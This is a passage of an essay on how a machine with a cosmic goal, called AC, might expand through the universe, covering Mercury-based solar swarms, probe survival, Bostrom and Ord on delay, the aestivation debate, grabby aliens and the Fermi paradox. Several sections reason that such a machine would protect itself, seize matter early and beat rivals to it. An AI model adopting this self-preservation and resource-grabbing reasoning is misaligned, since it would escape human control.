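The last column assumes that a swarm of mirrors and collectors around the Sun captures its light with an efficiency of one third, and that electromagnetic launchers turn half of the captured energy into motion.

The swarm would be built from Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels would power machines that dig up rock and throw it into orbit, where other machines would turn it into more collectors. These would beam energy back for more digging. If each batch took five years to process, Mercury would be used up in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. If the replicators weighed 500 tonnes each, powering their launches would take between about 900 and 11,400 years.

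Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram would destroy a probe. They estimate from the amount of dust between galaxies that about one probe in 31 would survive the longest journey, so they would send 40 to each galaxy. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of the dust. If there were ten times as much, only about one in 7 × 10^14 would survive that journey. The mass of the rocket is almost as sensitive to the probe's speed. Stopping a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light takes a fission rocket of about 31 tonnes, but stopping it from 80 per cent takes one of 32 million tonnes.

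The expansion of space also slows a coasting probe. One launched at half the speed of light can reach only galaxies that are now within about 4 billion light-years. On Ord's figures, a craft that refuelled on the way to keep up its speed would get about twice as far, and so could reach roughly eight times as many galaxies.

### The price of waiting

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) writes that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms" and calculates how many human lives are lost through delay. He counts 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes ours, and supposes that machinery around each could perform 10^42 operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10^17 operations a second, so the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated people at a time. He estimates that about 10^29 lives are lost for every second of delay. If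 only ten billion biological people could live around each star, the loss would still be more than 10^13 lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of what they offer, while human extinction would lose all of it. He estimates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

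*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) similarly rejects "a grand strategy of haste", because the reachable universe shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year. At that rate, losing 1 per cent takes about 50 million years. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it makes the project even one part in five billion more likely to succeed.

A machine that judges outcomes by total computation could reason in the same way. A machine with AC's goal may lose even less by waiting, since extra galaxies help it only by raising its chance of success. Suppose that chance rises with the square root of the matter the machine controls. If it waits 50 million years, it then loses 1 per cent of the matter but only half a per cent of the chance. It should spend that time checking its plans if doing so would improve the chance by more than the delay reduces it. Sending out a probe with a faulty copy of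 the goal would be an especially serious mistake, because the probe would become a rival and, if sent fast enough towards the edge of the reachable region, can get too far ahead for anything to catch it.

The risk of being destroyed gives the machine a better reason to move early than the loss of galaxies does. Suppose a machine confined to one solar system has a one-in-a-billion chance of being destroyed each year. That is five times the share of galaxies lost each year. The machine could remove much of the risk by spreading to a few other stars, without leaving the galaxy.

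How urgently the machine acted would depend mainly on whether it expected rivals, because they could greatly increase what it lost by waiting. Armstrong and Sandberg describe civilisations that would each be content to leave the universe alone but can't rely on the others to do the same. Since launching probes takes so few resources, each has a reason to send them first, if only to stop anyone else from using the matter. A million years' delay normally loses 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, but with rivals the machine could also lose every galaxy they secured in the meantime.

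### Spend the energy now or save it?

Once the machine has gathered matter, it has to decide when to use it. Sandberg and colleagues argue that it should lie dormant until the universe is colder, a strategy they call aestivation, after the summer equivalent of hibernation. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature, so a joule saved for about 1.4 × 10^12 years could erase 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used today. By this reckoning, the mass-energy of the Earth alone would eventually power more computation than the whole observable universe could now. The machine would expand first, since more matter still means more computation, then leave automatic guards to protect its stores and shut down almost everything else.

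If waiting multiplies computation this much, distant galaxies are worth less to a project that needs all its results in one place. About 2 billion galaxies are close enough for a probe to reach them and report back. But the probes would have to send their reports within about 150 billion years, when the background radiation would still be a six-thousandth as warm as it is now. Ord estimates that a single galaxy that waited 500 billion years might do as much computation as a billion galaxies that had to report early. A machine looking for one answer, as AC was, might therefore gain little from distant galaxies unless it could bring their matter home.

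Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the case for sleeping in their *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They argue that a machine uses up negentropy, not energy, when it erases information, and that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any date and any temperature.

To find where the argument for sleeping goes wrong, they first build a model in which it works. It has four parts:

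- a memory tape that gradually fills with random records of errors
- a store that can supply energy for work but can't absorb entropy
- a bath, meaning surroundings so large that the machine can't change their temperature, which cool on a fixed timetable
- an eraser that uses work to move entropy from the tape to the bath

The store can't absorb the entropy cleared from the tape, so all of it has to go into the bath, and Landauer's limit applies. If the bath cools to half its temperature, the same stored energy can clear twice as many bits, so a machine in this model should wait for the bath to cool.

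The store is the unrealistic part, because the real universe is full of matter at different temperatures, which can absorb a great deal of entropy before it all reaches the same temperature. Suppose the machine has two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, and each needs 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. An ideal engine running on the temperature difference can power the eraser and push the tape's entropy into the colder block. By the time both blocks reach 250 kelvin, their total entropy has risen by about 446 joules per kelvin, which is enough to erase about 5 × 10^25 bits. This process doesn't use the background radiation, so the machine gains nothing by waiting for the radiation to cool.

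### Greedy and patient machines

Waiting can pay once the machine's own matter has all reached one temperature. Suppose the machine has only a block at temperature T_R, in a colder bath at temperature T. The block gives up C joules for each kelvin it cools, so cooling it to T releases C(T_R − T) joules. All of this ends up in the bath and raises its entropy by C(T_R − T)/T. The block's own entropy falls by C ln(T_R/T). The difference between the two is the entropy that the machine can clear from its tape, so the number of bits it can erase is

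N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

Bennett and colleagues compare a greedy machine, which uses each temperature difference as soon as it appears, with a patient one, which waits until the bath has finished cooling.

For example, take a block at 300 kelvin and a bath that cools from 3 kelvin to about 0.003 kelvin. The greedy machine immediately cools its block to 3 kelvin, so the last bracket in the formula is about 94. It then keeps cooling the block as the bath cools, but heat flowing across a small temperature difference yields very little work. If the machine acts each time the bath's temperature halves, ten more rounds add about 3 to the 94. If it acts ten times as often, the hundred rounds add only about 0.25 in total, and the gain approaches zero as the steps get smaller. The patient machine waits until the bath reaches 0.003 kelvin, so its bracket is nearly 100,000 and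 it erases about a thousand times as many bits.

But the machine can put off this stage. It could build an insulated container, trap some of the background radiation inside, and use that as a second block. Putting entropy into the container doesn't sacrifice any later gain, because the machine still controls the radiation and could reverse the step. It could repeat this as long as there was unclaimed matter to build containers from. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting is worthwhile only after the machine controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it. Until then, the cooling of the universe gives it an extra reason to take over matter, even matter useless as fuel.

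Bennett and colleagues seem to have the stronger thermodynamic argument, and Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarised his side fairly. However, their machine must be almost perfectly reversible and stop its matter from leaking heat into space. A machine that let its waste heat escape into today's background radiation would lose erasures it could have made later. They also warn that their model ignores the thinning of the radiation as space expands, which might undermine both arguments. Ord later cited their objection but didn't try to settle the dispute. He treats the gain from waiting as an upper limit, since a computer that works reliably in such cold may be impossible to build.

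The dispute barely affects the machine's first steps, because both sides give it a reason to gather matter early. The two sides disagree about whether it should then become inactive.

### What the empty sky shows

If gathering matter early is a good strategy, someone else might already have done it. Armstrong and Sandberg also calculate how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from about 2.6 million galaxies. Probes launched five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light could have come from 388 million. Yet nobody has found any sign of such probes, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

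There may be no other civilisations. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the lack of any sign of them is surprising only if we trust our best guesses too much. Some of the factors that determine their number, such as how often life begins, are uncertain by many powers of ten. When they allow for the full range, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord find a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

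Another possibility is that expanding civilisations exist but are too far away for us to see yet. Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson develop this idea in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Their "loud" aliens, which Hanson also calls "grabby", spread quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

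Hanson and his co-authors assume that life must pass several very unlikely steps to reach our level. If there are n steps, the chance of having passed them all by time t grows as t^n, so most civilisations should arise late, on planets around long-lived stars. Humanity would then be strangely early. To explain this, they propose that grabby civilisations will fill the universe before most of those late civilisations can arise. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

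The sky could look empty even if this were true, because a civilisation that expands fast enough arrives soon after its light. Ignoring the expansion of space, if one started a billion light-years away and spread at half the speed of light, we would see its beginnings a billion years before it arrived. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, we would have only about ten million years' warning. And if grabby civilisations prevent others from arising, no one like us would exist in the regions they had taken.

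The estimate assumes that humanity is early and uses grabby civilisations to explain why. But we may not be early if there were only one or two hard steps and planets around the longest-lived stars can't support advanced life.

Expanding civilisations might also be asleep, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that some ways of saving mass-energy would be hard to hide. A civilisation able to convert any matter into energy could let the stars burn, since starlight carries away less than 0.1 per cent of their mass. Collisions between galaxies lose more mass, including dark matter, but steering one large galaxy clear of a collision over a billion years would release as much power as about 5 × 10^14 Suns. Moving galaxies together before cosmic expansion separated them would be just as conspicuous. Astronomers see neither, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that nobody in the surveyed universe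 is trying to assemble the largest possible connected store of mass-energy.

A machine like AC, which might want as much energy as possible in one place for a single problem, is similar to what they rule out. If Bennett and colleagues are right, ordinary starlight is also evidence against resource-saving civilisations nearby, because every shining star is losing negentropy that someone could have used. But the empty sky is weak evidence about what advanced machines would want, because it would look the same if nobody within view had ever built one.

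### Recognising the goal

Astronomers who saw someone take a planet apart and launch probes at millions of galaxies would still not know why. Armstrong and Sandberg list several possible motives for such a launch. Some groups might want to settle other galaxies or escape from a government, and the government might send probes to stop them. A whole civilisation might want to insure itself against disaster, or to claim the matter before anyone else did. None of these motives requires a goal about entropy. Bennett and colleagues note that their conclusions about saving energy would also apply to a civilisation devoted to galaxy-sized art projects.

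The machine would begin by protecting itself and gathering energy and computing power. A machine whose only goal was to win a chess tournament next year might do the same, so these first steps wouldn't reveal how far ahead the machine was planning. Launching a probe to a galaxy a billion light-years away would at least suggest a long-term goal, because the probe couldn't return anything for two billion years and would be of no direct use to a machine whose goal ended this century.

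Machines with different goals would begin to act differently when they chose how to use the resources they had gathered. A paperclip maker would use part of its energy to make paperclips, and a machine that values computation would run the computations it values. A machine with AC's goal would give up both for a slightly better chance of breaking the second law. But all three might spend their first century building the same power stations, and someone watching only the construction would struggle to tell them apart.
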